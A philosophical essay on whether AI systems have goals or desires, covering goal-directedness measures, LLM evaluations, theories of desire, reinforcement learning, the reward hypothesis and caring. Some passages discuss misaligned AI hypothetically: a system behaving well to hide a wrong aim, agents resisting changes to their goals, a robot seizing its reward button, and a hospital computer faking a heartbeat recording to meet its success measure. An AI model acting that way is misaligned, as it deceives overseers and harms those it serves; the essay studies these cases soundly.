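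A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1, because it is just as easy to predict. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could put a minus sign in front of such scores. The maximum score rises with the number of choices, so a mouse with ten two-way choices could score up to 10 bits. This makes sense if the score is an amount of evidence, since a longer run of choices can reveal more about a system's goal.

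In one of their experiments, an agent in a small grid earned a reward for reaching a goal square without falling off a cliff. They enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four. The agent acted optimally each time, yet its score for the goal fell as the goal grew, because success is weaker evidence of what a system is aiming at when many ways of acting would succeed. They then used an algorithm to search for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour, and the score for that function stayed high. The agent was heading for the nearest goal square, so this narrower goal fitted its behaviour better than the one they had rewarded.

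The measure does not reliably separate ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect an outcome only through an earlier one, the system scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later. If the detective's unlocked door leads to an arrest only through a break-in, he would score at least as high for the break-in as for the arrest. An observer could tell the difference with a new experiment, by offering him an arrest without a break-in and seeing whether he still left the door open.

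The score also depends on which outcomes the observer considers. Any system that acts without randomness gets the maximum score for the goal of performing exactly the actions it performs. MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring how strongly a language model aims at the text it writes would therefore not be very insightful. The measure is more informative for a language agent, which changes files and web pages that other things can also change.

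### Trying and being able

The 90% mouse may miss the cheese one time in ten because it isn't very keen on cheese, or because it has a poor nose. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate willingness from ability by comparing how well a system does with how well it could do if it used the abilities it has:

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\text{actual performance}-\text{random performance}}{\text{best performance its abilities allow}-\text{random performance}}$$

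A system that does its best scores 1 even if its best is poor. In one task, a language model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower from a set of up to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high, using a measuring tool that gave a slightly different reading each time. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. If a model can measure well enough to average 17 but its towers average only 16, it scores 0.5.

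Everitt and colleagues assessed what the models could do by giving them each part of the job separately, such as estimating the height of one block. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then started building without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" narrowed the gap but did not close it. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable about each of them.

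Models have improved so much since then that these scores are a poor guide to how hard the agents of late 2026 try. The method is still useful, but a low score can have more than one explanation. Everitt and colleagues measured effort only toward the goal in the prompt, and they point out that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early could be weakly directed at building the tower, or it could be following that training. An interpretationist would decide between these explanations by checking whether the same model is also careless on tasks where taking more care doesn't require a longer answer.

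### Whether the pattern is in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard think that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective, and argue for this with variations on the mouse example. In one, the mouse searches a grid that contains no cheese. No strategy can succeed, so all strategies are equally good, and a determined search looks the same as wandering about. In another, a stone takes the mouse's place. The stone can't move, so its best strategy for getting the cheese is the same as acting at random.

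MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores 0 for an outcome it cannot affect, so the stone scores 0. Everitt and colleagues' formula gives no answer for the stone, because it divides zero by zero. Either result is acceptable for a stone. The empty grid is a harder case, because a hungry mouse that searches it does seem to be after cheese, just as people have dug for treasure that nobody ever buried. MacDermott and colleagues say that their score measures only the evidence from a chosen set of variables, and that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goals. An interpretationist can add that the mouse's goal shows in its behaviour in other grids that do contain cheese.

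Rajcic and Søgaard also put two mice in the grid, each able to smell the cheese and watch the other. If one mouse heads away from the cheese, the other has to judge whether it is bluffing or just bad at following a scent, and that depends on what the first mouse expects the second to do. The causal diagram now contains loops, which the single-agent measure can't handle. Methods from game theory can, but the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical limit, since real agents constantly interact with people and with one another. But it doesn't show that there is no fact about what goals the mice have, and Rajcic and Søgaard grant that failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent.

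Their objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse's behaviour may not show whether it wants this piece of cheese or any piece, whether it would go for cheese it could eat only tomorrow, or whether it is after cheese at all rather than an end to its hunger. An experimenter can settle some of these questions by swapping the cheese for something else, but can always add another condition to the goal and ask again. MacDermott and colleagues' grid has the same problem on a small scale, since an observer who saw only the agent's moves would have credited it with a narrower goal than the one they had rewarded. Perhaps the interpretationist should accept some vagueness, since even a person who wants cheese has usually not decided whether cheese tomorrow would do.

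Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system wouldn't help determine its goals. Two systems can pursue the same goal by different mechanisms, so a probe trained on one may fail on the other. Part of what makes something a goal may also lie outside the system. A mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may be finding cheese without representing cheese, and an astronaut on her way to the Evening Star is on her way to Venus whether she knows it or not. Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This result is weaker support than the other two arguments. The probes that found the Othello board read activations, and failing to read goals from raw weights is little evidence that activations don't reveal them.

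They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system, and that researchers would do better to watch how agents behave in realistic simulations.

An interpretationist can accept that the score depends on a description but deny that this makes it subjective. Dennett called belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", though one that people can discern only by taking up the intentional stance. A passenger walking down the aisle of a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the track, and both speeds are objective. Similarly, an observer has to choose a goal and a set of outcomes before calculating a score, but the 90% mouse then scores 0.53 whatever the observer wants. Anyone who insisted that it was trying to avoid the cheese would usually be wrong about where it went next.

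List makes the stronger claim that agency is a real capacity of the system. For List, the success of the intentional stance is evidence of agency, much as the success of theories that assume gravity is evidence that gravity exists. This answers Rajcic and Søgaard more firmly, but it gives up part of interpretationism. If successful prediction is only evidence that a system has goals, having goals must consist in something else.

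The interpretationist's reply also leaves a practical problem, which the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised in a comment on jbkjr's summary. Worries about AI concern what a system will do in situations that nobody has observed. Past success in predicting a system with the intentional stance doesn't explain why those predictions should stay accurate. Shah thinks the explanation has to come from elsewhere, such as how the system works inside. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) supports this concern by noting that a capable system with the wrong aim may behave well because good behaviour serves that aim, so its record looks the same as that of a system with the right aim.

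### Long tasks and wanting

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued that being able to finish long, difficult tasks and wanting things are nearly the same fact. Soares thought it was no coincidence that AI systems at the time did badly at projects such as large feats of engineering and also showed little sign of wanting anything. The world is too big and too surprising for anyone to plan a long project fully in advance. A biologist who tried would need instructions for every possible result of the first experiment and of each experiment that might follow. So anything that finishes such a project has to notice when things go wrong and find another way to the same end. Soares uses wanting something "in the behaviorist sense" to mean turning back toward a target whatever gets in the way. The claim is not about feelings, and Soares added that the target need not be the one the system's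 makers trained it for.

Paul Christiano, who also works on AI safety, replied that a system could be very good at answering "which action would get the most X?" without pursuing X. Someone could ask it again after every setback and follow its advice to the end of a long project. If they asked about Y the next day, it would advise them equally well on Y. We can say that such a system wants whatever the prompt specifies, but then its users can change what it wants by changing the prompt. The usual arguments for danger from AI assume that they can't. Christiano thought that Soares's argument was persuasive in large part because it switched between a weak and a strong sense of "want".

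A chess program that wins no matter how its opponent plays steers the board toward checkmate, and Soares counted this as a limited kind of wanting. But if the opponent tips the board over, the program does nothing about it.

Others compared long-running AI systems to corporations. A company can spend twenty years building a railway even if nobody who works there cares whether the railway exists. The surveyor wants to finish this week's stretch, and the accountant wants to close the books. Similarly, a program might call on a language model for one small step at a time, and no call would need to aim beyond its own step. The long-term goal therefore need not belong to the model, but this is less reassuring about the system as a whole. The company still corrects course toward building its railway, and a farmer whose house stands in the way has reason to worry.

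Soares's starting point is now out of date. By late 2026, language agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, partly by working around whatever fails along the way. During a task, these agents want things in Soares's sense. That fits the claim that wanting goes together with the ability to do long tasks, but it doesn't refute Christiano, because the target usually comes from a prompt and a new prompt can replace it. An agent would be better evidence for the strong sense of "want" if it kept pursuing its target in work where nobody had asked for it, or resisted people who tried to change that target. Being able to finish long tasks doesn't show whether an agent would do either.

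### From answering questions to having goals

Cappelen and Dever think that a much shorter piece of behaviour is enough. Anyone who uses ChatGPT can see that it answers questions. Answering a question is an action, they argue, anything that acts has intentions, and anything with intentions has the goal of carrying them out, so ChatGPT has goals. These include lasting goals, such as answering its users' questions helpfully, and passing ones, such as winning a game. If you give it a chess position and ask it to choose between playing to win and playing to lose, it can do so and then play accordingly.

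They treat behaviour as evidence of a goal, not as what having a goal consists in, so, like List, they are not strict interpretationists. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we conclude that he is the murderer, and the mere possibility that he is innocent gives us no reason to doubt it. For the same reason, they are not persuaded by philosophers' stories about imaginary machines that talk perfectly but understand nothing. To persuade them, a sceptic would have to name something that a mind requires and show that ChatGPT lacks it.

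Cappelen and Dever wouldn't conclude that a system lacks a goal because a probe failed to find the right representation, since they think a system can have a mental state that such methods miss. They also think these methods can find a pattern that isn't a mental state. If neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever you thought about Aristotle, that wouldn't show that you were thinking about Argentina.

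The argument depends mostly on its first step. A sceptic will accept that ChatGPT produces text that answers questions, but deny that it answers them in the sense that requires an intention. Cappelen and Dever reply that we infer minds from answers without hesitation when we deal with people, and that refusing to do so for a chatbot is special pleading unless the sceptic can point to a difference that matters. This reply has some force, but less than they suggest, because pretraining leaves a language model in the novelist's position, which people who answer questions are not usually in.

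Suppose a user asks a model to play the novelist's miser and then questions it about his sister's house. The model will answer as a man who wants the house would, and by Cappelen and Dever's steps those answers are evidence that someone wants it. The better explanation is that the model is playing a part, and the user can test this by ending the story and asking for a soup recipe. If the house immediately drops out of the model's answers, the goal was only the miser's. But "helpful assistant" may also be a part, and this test can't detect that because the model would still be playing the assistant when it gave the recipe.

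## The view that wanting needs motivation, reward or feeling

A chatbot that plays the helpful assistant in every conversation acts as if it wanted to help. Whether it actually wants to depends on what wanting is, and philosophers have mostly given one of three answers. Wanting an outcome may mean being disposed to bring it about, being disposed to take pleasure in it, or treating it as a reward and learning from it. People usually do all three at once, so human examples rarely show which one matters, but engineers can build machines that do only one.

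### Motivation

On the motivational theory, a desire is a disposition to act. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Nora desires tea because she is disposed to get herself some. She may also feel good about tea and keep thinking about it, but these are only side effects. Stalnaker's definition from the last section is a version of this theory, and a machine can meet the theory's conditions fairly easily. The delivery robot wants a package at door 12 if it is disposed to get one there, given its map and its other orders.

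The lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* describe Warren Quinn's character Radioman, who is a problem for the theory. He is in a state that makes him turn on radios, though he sees no good in doing so and it has nothing to do with his other concerns. He has the disposition, but he seems to have no reason to turn on a radio, and it is odd to say that he wants to. Habits raise a similar problem. Tan's undergraduate thesis *Can machines have desires?* describes a man who tends to leave the refrigerator door open when he is very hungry, and is annoyed hours later to find that the milk has gone off.

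There also seem to be desires without a disposition to act. You may want someone to love you whatever you do, and there is nothing you can do to satisfy that desire. Galen Strawson imagined Weather Watchers, creatures that cannot move but delight in sunshine and dread storms. A motivational theorist can say that such creatures only wish for sunshine. Tan answers that discovering a way to get what you wish for changes your beliefs but not your attitude to the thing. If so, a desire is distinct from the disposition to act that it produces in someone who sees a way to satisfy it.

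### Feeling

Hedonic theories can easily account for the Weather Watchers' desires. On the usual version, you want an outcome if you are disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to you that it has happened. Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, instead says that you want an outcome if you are disposed to feel pleasure in it when you imagine it.

Some experiments suggest that wanting can occur without pleasure. In a 1991 study that Tan discusses, people with a history of heroin addiction pressed a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes to get 3.75 milligrams of morphine, a dose they had rated as worthless. They would not do the same work for salt water. In another study, electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus made rats eat eagerly without the tongue movements and paw-licking that usually show a rat likes its food. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge concluded that the brain has separate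 systems for "wanting" and "liking".

These results count more against the usual hedonic theory than against Smithies's. The morphine study measured how the dose felt, and someone can enjoy the thought of a drug that turns out to disappoint. But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also think a moral desire could move someone to do their duty without any pleasure, which would be a counterexample to both versions.

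On a hedonic theory, a machine must be capable of pleasure to want anything. If pleasure has to be conscious and machines can't be conscious, no machine wants anything, however well it plans. But *Pleasure and Desire*, a post on the Brains blog, argues that pleasure can be unconscious, as with the signals the brain receives from the gut about sugar and fat. On that account, pleasure is a representation that carries information about adaptive value (roughly, what is good for the organism) and guides decisions and learning. A machine could have a state that plays this role, although it is unclear what would count as adaptive value for a delivery robot.

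### Reward

Fred Dretske and, later, Timothy Schroeder tied desire to learning. In Schroeder's version, to want an outcome for its own sake is to use one's capacity to represent it to "constitute" it as a reward. This means that representing the outcome as having happened tends to contribute to a learning signal, which strengthens whatever dispositions led up to the outcome. A dog wants a biscuit because getting one tends to teach the dog to repeat what it just did.

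Tan defends this theory by comparing reward to water. Water is clear, drinkable and tasteless, but being H₂O makes it water, because that explains its other properties. In the brain, cells that release dopamine produce the learning signal, and their activity helps cause both action and pleasure. The signal therefore explains the other marks of reward, and Tan concludes that producing it makes something a reward. Tan argues separately that to want something is to constitute it as a reward, because desires and rewards have matching effects on what we do, feel and learn.

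The signal alone can't be enough for wanting, though. In a 2001 experiment, Bao, Chan and Merzenich played rats a tone and then stimulated their dopamine cells directly. The rats' hearing areas reorganised to process that tone better, but not when the researchers blocked the dopamine receptors. The rats learned, but nothing suggests that they wanted to hear the tone. Schroeder's definition doesn't count this as wanting, because it requires the rat's representation of an outcome to produce the signal, and here an electrode did. Patrick Butlin has another complaint. According to a PhilPeople abstract of his 2017 paper on hunger, his own theory, unlike Schroeder's, sharply distinguishes desires from basic drives such as the drive for food.

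A machine could meet Schroeder's definition without feelings or a body. It would need a learning process and a representation of an outcome that feeds into that process in the right way. Many AI systems learn from something that engineers call reward.

### How an actor-critic system learns

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a number, the reward, after each one. In actor-critic systems, a common kind, the actor picks actions according to the system's policy, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come from each situation. Suppose engineers build a delivery robot this way and give it a reward of 1 when a package reaches door 12 and 0 at every other step.

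The robot starts in the lobby with a package, a situation we can call s. The policy gives the main lift and the service lift a probability of 50% each, and the robot happens to take the service lift. It comes out in the corridor that leads to door 12, a new situation, s′. The reward r is 0, because the package hasn't arrived. The system now calculates the prediction error:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

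V(s) is the critic's estimate for the lobby and V(s′) is its estimate for the corridor. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. If V(s) is 0.4, V(s′) is 0.8 and γ is 0.9, then δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.32. The error is positive, so things are going better than the critic estimated.

If the critic then moves a tenth of the way toward the better estimate, V(s) rises from 0.4 to 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.432. The actor also becomes more likely to repeat the action it has just taken when it is in the same situation. With a typical update rule and a learning rate of 0.5, the probability of taking the service lift rises from 50% to about 54%. Over many trips, credit for each delivery passes back from the door to the corridor and then to the lobby.

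Tan describes such a system learning to balance a pole on a moving cart, but uses the simpler formula δ = r − V, which leaves out the value of the next situation. The omission matters for the reward theory because the robot in the example learned from a step that brought no reward.

### Looking for the desire in a learning robot

Once fully trained, this robot can still constitute a package at door 12 as a reward, even though the delivery produces no learning. The critic's estimate just before delivery is 1, the reward is 1 and no further reward follows, so δ is 0. Schroeder's definition allows the desire to remain because it requires only that the outcome tend to contribute to the signal, and δ would be −1 if the package failed to arrive. Reaching the corridor also contributes to the signal, through V(s′), but only because deliveries have followed it. A reward theorist should therefore count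 only contributions through r, since otherwise the theory would imply that the robot wants the corridor for its own sake.

The other part of the definition is harder to meet. If the robot's own vision system recognises the package on the mat and this sets r to 1, the robot uses its capacity to represent the outcome, much as Schroeder requires. But if a technician watching a video feed presses a button to set r to 1, the robot may learn the route without representing a package at door 12. Tan uses Shea's theory of representation to argue that the numbers inside an actor-critic system have content because the system uses their correlations to balance the pole. Tan concludes that the system treats r as a reward. Even if this is right, it doesn't follow that the system treats an upright pole as a reward.

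The reward signal, r, is a poor candidate for the desire. A desire lasts while it is unsatisfied, but r stays at 0 until the package arrives, so r is more like a sign that the desire has been satisfied.

The critic's estimates do last, and they are higher for situations closer to a delivery. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes identifies desires with such estimates in systems that plan by predicting the results of each action. The estimates determine which plan those systems carry out, but in our robot they only train the actor. An engineer could therefore delete the critic after training without changing how the robot drives.

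A motivational theorist would choose the policy, because it is what moves the robot. But the policy may be just a set of habits, such as taking the service lift from the lobby and turning left in the corridor. If so, the robot is like the man who leaves the refrigerator open.

On Schroeder's theory, the robot's desire to deliver packages is the standing connection by which its representation of a delivered package produces reward. This connection exists on the robot's first day, when it still drives around at random, so the theory implies that the robot wants deliveries before it can do anything to make them. Similarly, a newborn baby may want milk before it knows how to get any.

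### Butlin on agency

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) asks what makes something an agent, rather than starting with desire. He begins with Dretske's account, on which action requires learning. For example, a bird pecks at red pellets, likes them and learns to eat them. A state of its visual system that correlates with red pellets comes to cause pecking, partly because of that correlation.

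Butlin objects that AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, meets the same conditions. A pattern of activity that goes with pandas comes to cause the output "panda" because it goes with pandas, yet AlexNet pursues no goal. Its outputs don't affect which photograph comes next, and its training only compares each output with the correct label. It lacks sensitivity to instrumental value, the value an action has because of what it leads to. On Butlin's account, an agent is something that has learned to produce outputs because they contribute to success over a series of interactions. A system that learns Atari games from the screen and the score can learn to make a move that gains no points now but leads to many later.

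This account gives some surprising verdicts:

| System | Agent? | Butlin's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | No | It learns the right output for each input separately |
| Game player that learns from the score | Yes | It learns to act for the sake of later reward |
| The same player with learning switched off | Yes | Its past learning still explains its moves |
| Planner that receives a full model of its world from programmers | No | It has learned nothing |
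| Network that learns to copy the game player's moves | No | Its own training ignored what the moves lead to |
| Language model after pretraining only | No | In training, its outputs never changed its later inputs |

Butlin's view is hardest to accept in the case of the copying network, which makes the same moves as the original player. An interpretationist would therefore attribute the same goals to both. Butlin holds that whether an output is an action depends on why the system produces it, and the two networks differ in why they produce their moves. On this view, agency depends on a system's history, and someone who only wants to predict its next move can ignore whether it is an agent.

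According to *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023), systems that use a model of their surroundings to search through possible futures act for reasons, or do something close to it.

Butlin judges language models more favourably in a later paper, summarised in *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*. Chatbots without further training are now borderline, because they may learn what works while reading a prompt. Chatbots trained on human feedback qualify, though their training rewarded single replies rather than whole conversations. This reservation is now much weaker, because developers have since trained models on multi-step tasks. The Smallville residents also qualify. The clearest case is Reflexion, a language agent that evaluates its own attempts and uses the results in its next attempt.

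For Butlin, none of this is enough for desire. He grants that language agents represent their goals, which many animals may not do, but thinks the example of Radioman shows that a goal must do more than combine with beliefs to cause action. He therefore requires that a system use its goals in practical reasoning and acquire them in a way that tends to make them coherent. Frustration leads us to revise desires that clash, some desires fade as our activities change, and we endorse some and suppress others. The Smallville residents reflect on their memories but not on their goals, which stay as the designers wrote them. Whether they reason practically depends on whether their language model has learned to do that, or only to predict the text that someone reasoning practically would write.

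Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reach the opposite conclusion about the same agents because they require less for an agent to have desires. Butlin's conditions describe human desires well, but some may be typical of desire without being necessary for it. A toddler can want a biscuit and also want to keep her hands clean, even though she has done very little to make her desires coherent.

### When learning stops

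The weights of a deployed language model don't change while people use it. If a desire is a connection between an outcome and a learning signal, the model seems to lose its desires when its developers stop training it.

If an engineer copied the learning robot and switched off learning in the copy, the two robots would drive to door 12 in the same way and recover from the same setbacks for the rest of the morning. It is hard to believe that only the original would want to make deliveries. Similarly, if a drug stopped someone from learning for an afternoon and changed nothing else, they would surely still want lunch. Tan cites patients with extreme Parkinson's disease, who lose the cells that release dopamine and become paralysed. But dopamine both teaches and drives action, so such cases don't settle whether wanting requires learning.

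A reward theorist can reply that the copy keeps its desire as long as the connection is intact and only needs switching on. This works for the robot if its vision system would still set r to 1, but it doesn't work for most language models, because the software that computed their rewards was usually a separate program that developers don't include in the deployed model. The theorist could say that the model never had desires of this kind, even during training. Or the theorist could follow Butlin on agency and let past learning count, but then the desire would consist in a disposition to act that learning left behind.

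A model with frozen weights can still learn in some ways, however. In the 2026 talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin mentions algorithm distillation, in which a network links rewards in its input to the observations and actions that came before them, and then acts differently. A language agent that writes "the supplier answers faster by phone" in its notes has also learned something that will affect its next task. If achieving a certain outcome regularly made such an agent repeat what had led to it, that outcome would work much like a reward.

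In a talk on valenced experiences, those that feel good or bad, Butlin asks what a state would have to do to be one, apart from being conscious. It would have to pick out something present or imagined, such as an action, a situation or an object. It would also have to motivate a response that treats that thing as good or bad, such as continuing the action, avoiding the situation or approaching the object. Someone conditioned to turn left at a junction does not thereby treat the junction as good or bad. Butlin adds, more tentatively, that the state should feed into further thinking rather than cause action directly.

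The reward signal in ordinary training does badly on this test. The reward changes the weights only after the network has processed its input and produced an output. It can't affect how the network processed that input, so it can't be the network's evaluation of it. The Atari player's estimates of the value of each action do somewhat better, but Butlin compares them to feelings of motivation, because they come at the end of the evaluation process. The value network in the Go program AlphaGo is more promising, because it scores positions the program might reach and so affects which move it makes. It does this during play, after training has finished, and Butlin sees no reason to think that such states require continued reinforcement learning. Language models may have evaluative states too, including representations of emotions.

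If these conditions are roughly right, a hedonic theorist need not hold that desire ends when learning stops. But AlphaGo's scores meet only the functional conditions. Most hedonic theories also require that a good position feel good to AlphaGo, and the scores don't show that it does.

### Whether trained systems aim at reward

Byrnes thinks the common claim that a reinforcement learner wants reward is usually mistaken, even for systems that plan. He describes such a system as an agent with desires and a little demon, representing the learning rule, that edits them. When an event brings more reward than the agent's desires predicted, the demon makes whatever the agent was thinking about more desirable. The agent then pursues those things, such as food or friendship, and need not know that reward exists.

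The formula for δ helps explain why learning about reward doesn't automatically make an agent want it. Suppose a child discovers that eating sweets predicts a reward. Once the prediction is accurate, δ is 0 and the editing stops. Years later she learns that the same reward involves signals in her brain. Since the sweets already predict the reward, no error is left to make the brain signals desirable. Byrnes allows that an agent may come to want reward among other things, and thinks most people have a weak desire for it, but he distinguishes this from wanting only reward.

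The best reply is that training can vary widely. Engineers might train a robot in thousands of buildings, scoring it on packages in one, watering plants in another and switching off lights in a third. A robot attached to packages would do badly in most of them, while one that worked out what raised the score in each building, and did it, would do well everywhere. Broad training therefore favours systems that pursue reward, either for itself or as a means to some further end, or that pursue something that always goes with reward. More capable systems are also better at working out what the score depends on.

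This reply makes it more plausible that some systems will aim at reward, but it doesn't show that a given system does. During training, a robot that wants to do each job well behaves like one that wants the score. They differ when someone offers a switch that raises the score without work, since only the robot that wants the score has a reason to press it. Byrnes says he wouldn't control a robot with a literal reward button, because the robot might or might not want to seize the button.

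The motivational and reward theories can also diverge widely. Suppose that every package in training had a yellow label, and that the delivery robot learned to bring anything yellow to door 12, although its vision system gives a reward only for packages. Schroeder's reward theory implies that the robot wants packages at the door, while the motivational theory implies that it wants yellow things there. If the engineers now switch learning off and someone leaves a yellow cushion in the lobby, the robot will carry it upstairs. The motivational theory better predicts this behavior, but the reward theory better predicts how the robot would change if learning resumed, since the cushion would bring no reward and the robot would gradually stop carrying cushions.

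### What the reward hypothesis establishes

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, received over time. Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out exactly when this is true in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022). They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and of gambles between histories. They prove that a reward function can express the ranking if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms.

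Four of these are the standard axioms of expected utility theory:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the ranking puts one above the other or treats them as equally good.
- Transitivity: the ranking never goes in a circle.
- Independence: if you prefer an apple to a banana, you also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to a coin flip between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if you rank the apple above the banana and the banana above the chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.

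The new axiom concerns time. Putting the same step t in front of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1. Given all five axioms, there is a reward r for each step such that

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here t·h is the history h with the step t in front of it, and u is a utility that is higher for whatever ranks higher.

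Some ordinary goals break these rules. Suppose you want the robot to go up in one lift and come down in the other. Changing which lift it takes up reverses the preference about which it should take down, but multiplying by γ(t) can only shrink a preference or leave it unchanged. Engineers can get around this by including the lift the robot took up in its current observation. Another example is a taxi company's goal of maximising income while keeping average energy use below a limit. Bowling and colleagues show that goals of this form can violate both independence and continuity.

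The theorem is about expressing a goal, and it starts from a ranking that someone or something already has. Bowling and colleagues apply it both to an agent's own preferences and to those of a designer who wants a separate agent to carry them out. The reward function can be the same in both cases. Any reward function of this kind also yields a ranking that satisfies the axioms, even for a machine that picks its actions by rolling dice. The theorem does not imply that a system trained on a reward will maximise it or represent the ranking internally. If an engineer wants packages at door 12, expresses that goal perfectly as a reward function and trains a robot on it, whether the robot also wants the packages there is still an open question.

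## The view that goals need a subject to whom things matter

Even a delivery robot trained on a perfect reward function may be indifferent to whether its packages arrive. Some philosophers think that wanting requires a subject to whom things matter, and that a robot isn't one. They disagree about what makes something such a subject. Some say it is commitment, and that things matter to someone who has staked part of who they are on them, as a scientist may on a theory or a parent on a child. Others say it is life, and that things matter to any organism, even a bacterium, because it will die unless it keeps itself going. Commitment and the need to stay alive can easily occur separately. A scholar can stake her career on a theory that does nothing to keep her alive, and a bacterium needs food to live but has never committed itself to anything.

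### Giving a damn

In 1979 the philosopher John Haugeland wrote that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". In *Haugeland’s understanding*, Lemelin (2025) reconstructs the argument behind this line and applies it to language models. Haugeland was asking what understanding language requires. A reader makes sense of words by fitting them into a larger whole, which is sometimes just a set of rules. For example, a chess computer's output counts as a certain queen move only given the board position produced by earlier moves.

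Understanding other sentences takes common sense. In "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet", "it" could grammatically refer to the bathtub, but anyone who knows what people do with wet coats will take it to mean the coat. To understand a story, a reader has to grasp the whole situation. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of course notes on Haugeland, includes the tale of Khoja, who sees the moon at the bottom of a well and tries to fish it out with a hook. The hook snags on a rock, then comes loose, and he falls on his back. He sees the moon in the sky and is proud of having put it back.

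Haugeland thought that a being can't really read unless it also cares about who it is. Khoja is funny because he is proud of himself for nothing, and a reader who had never felt proud or foolish would miss the joke. Haugeland held that guilt, foolishness, success and even death mean nothing to a being unless it cares about itself as a lasting whole.

The computers of 1979 couldn't interpret the raincoat sentence. Lemelin grants that language models now can, and that they also handle rules and stories well. Researchers who once ran the field's main test of such sentences concede that the models have passed it. Haugeland's case against machines therefore now rests entirely on his claim that they don't care.

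Lemelin explains what caring adds by drawing on Martin Heidegger, who used the word "care" for the basic structure of human existence. A person is already in a situation she didn't choose, is absorbed in what she is doing, and is on her way to becoming someone. Lemelin's example is a biologist who studies cell division. The norms of her discipline define what would count as a normal, odd or impossible division, and she keeps to those norms because getting cells right is part of who she is. If her results persistently don't fit, she may have to give up the theory or even the discipline, and then she has to ask who she is without it. The death that matters in Haugeland's argument is this collapse of a way of life, which a person can go through in good health. A language model has no way of life to lose, so Lemelin concludes that it doesn't understand what it writes.

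Heidegger's account also applies to goals. Rousse (2016), in *Care, Death, and Time in Heidegger and Frankfurt*, uses William Blattner's example to distinguish getting tenure from being a teacher. Someone who gets tenure has achieved the goal and can forget about it, but nobody finishes being a teacher while still living as one. Getting tenure matters because it is part of that life. A machine might have many goals like getting tenure but nothing like being a teacher to make them matter.

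### Frankfurt's root in survival

Harry Frankfurt reached a similar view without Heidegger's vocabulary. As Rousse explains, Frankfurt thought that a desire can last for just an instant, but that people who care about something necessarily think of themselves as having a future. He thought that caring about something is largely a matter of guiding oneself by it, but that it also involves being vulnerable to loss. The guidance looks easier to build than the vulnerability. A language agent that spent months arranging its work around keeping one piece of software running would be doing some of what Frankfurt described, but it is unclear in what sense the agent would lose anything if the software failed.

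Frankfurt and Heidegger disagree about where caring comes from. Frankfurt traced it to a "love of living", an instinct for self-preservation set by our biology, and even explained our dread of boredom as a form of that instinct. On Heidegger's view, as Rousse presents it, any commitment can be revised, including the commitment to staying alive. If Frankfurt is right, a machine with no drive to survive lacks the source of human commitments, and the commitment version of the view depends on the survival version, whereas if Heidegger is right, biology matters less and a machine needs an identity that could be at stake.

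Both views may demand too much reflection. In *Caring and Internality*, Jaworska argues that young children and people with Alzheimer's disease can care about things without reflecting on their own motives. A three-year-old who is distraught over a lost toy rabbit cares about the rabbit, though she has never taken responsibility for a way of life. Haugeland could plausibly say that she isn't yet capable of full understanding, but he couldn't say that she doesn't give a damn.

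### The patient and the recording

Spivak (2026), in *Who cares about a computation?*, gives an account of caring that a toddler might satisfy. To care about something is to see a possibility for it, such as a happy life for a child, and to stay faithful to that possibility "beyond any particular model, measurement, or goal". In Spivak's example, a hospital puts a computer in charge of a patient and tells it that success means detecting a heartbeat. The computer installs a device that plays the sound of a heartbeat, so its definition of success is still met when the patient dies. Someone who cared about the patient and learned of the device would rush to the bed. She wouldn't need a better definition of success than the computer's, because she wouldn't be attending only to a definition.

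This suggests testing a system by making its representation of success false, giving it a way to discover the error, and seeing whether it acts on the representation or the facts. Suppose that someone tapes a photograph of a package to the mat at door 12, and the delivery robot's camera mistakes it for a package. The robot can still detect the weight of the real package on its back. If it drives off, its goal was to see a package there, and if it unloads, the goal was more likely about the package. An engineer who found "package at door 12" in the robot's memory could not have predicted from that which it would do. The test requires that the robot be able to discover the difference, since a nurse who misses an emergency because of a broken monitor isn't uncaring.

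The obvious fix in the hospital example is a better objective, one that adds blood pressure, oxygen and brain activity to the heartbeat. But the computer might then meet it with four recordings. With enough measurements, treating the patient will be easier than faking them all, and the computer will behave well until someone invents a way of faking them that is easier than treatment.

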